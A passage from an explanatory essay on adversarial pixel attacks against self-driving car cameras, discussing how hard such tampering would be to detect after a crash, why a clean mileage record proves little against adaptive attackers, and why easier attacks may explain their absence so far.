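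A small pixel change would also be difficult to find after a crash. Investigators can see fog in a video and photograph a patch that is still on a sign, but a change of a few brightness levels is nearly invisible, and video compression can alter or remove it. If the attacker changed the data after the point where the car records its video, the recording would contain no trace of the change. Investigators would need a reason to look for one. None of the 24 requests in NHTSA's letter concerns deliberate interference with the camera image, which is understandable in an investigation of glare and dust.

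Even a complete record showing no attacks would offer little reassurance about security. After three million miles without a particular natural failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it happens less than once per million miles, provided that future driving resembles past driving. An attacker can break that condition by choosing when and where to act. Unlike fog, an attack can also become more common after it is published, because others can copy it, and one attack may work on every car that runs the same software.

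This argument does not show that pixel attacks are likely. Someone who can alter the data between a car's camera and its network may also be able to interfere with the steering or brakes, and someone at the roadside can cover a stop sign. These easier methods may be one reason no pixel attack is known to have caused a crash. That reason would weaken if manufacturers secured the steering and brakes but left the camera data exposed, or if patches that work throughout a car's approach became easy to obtain.
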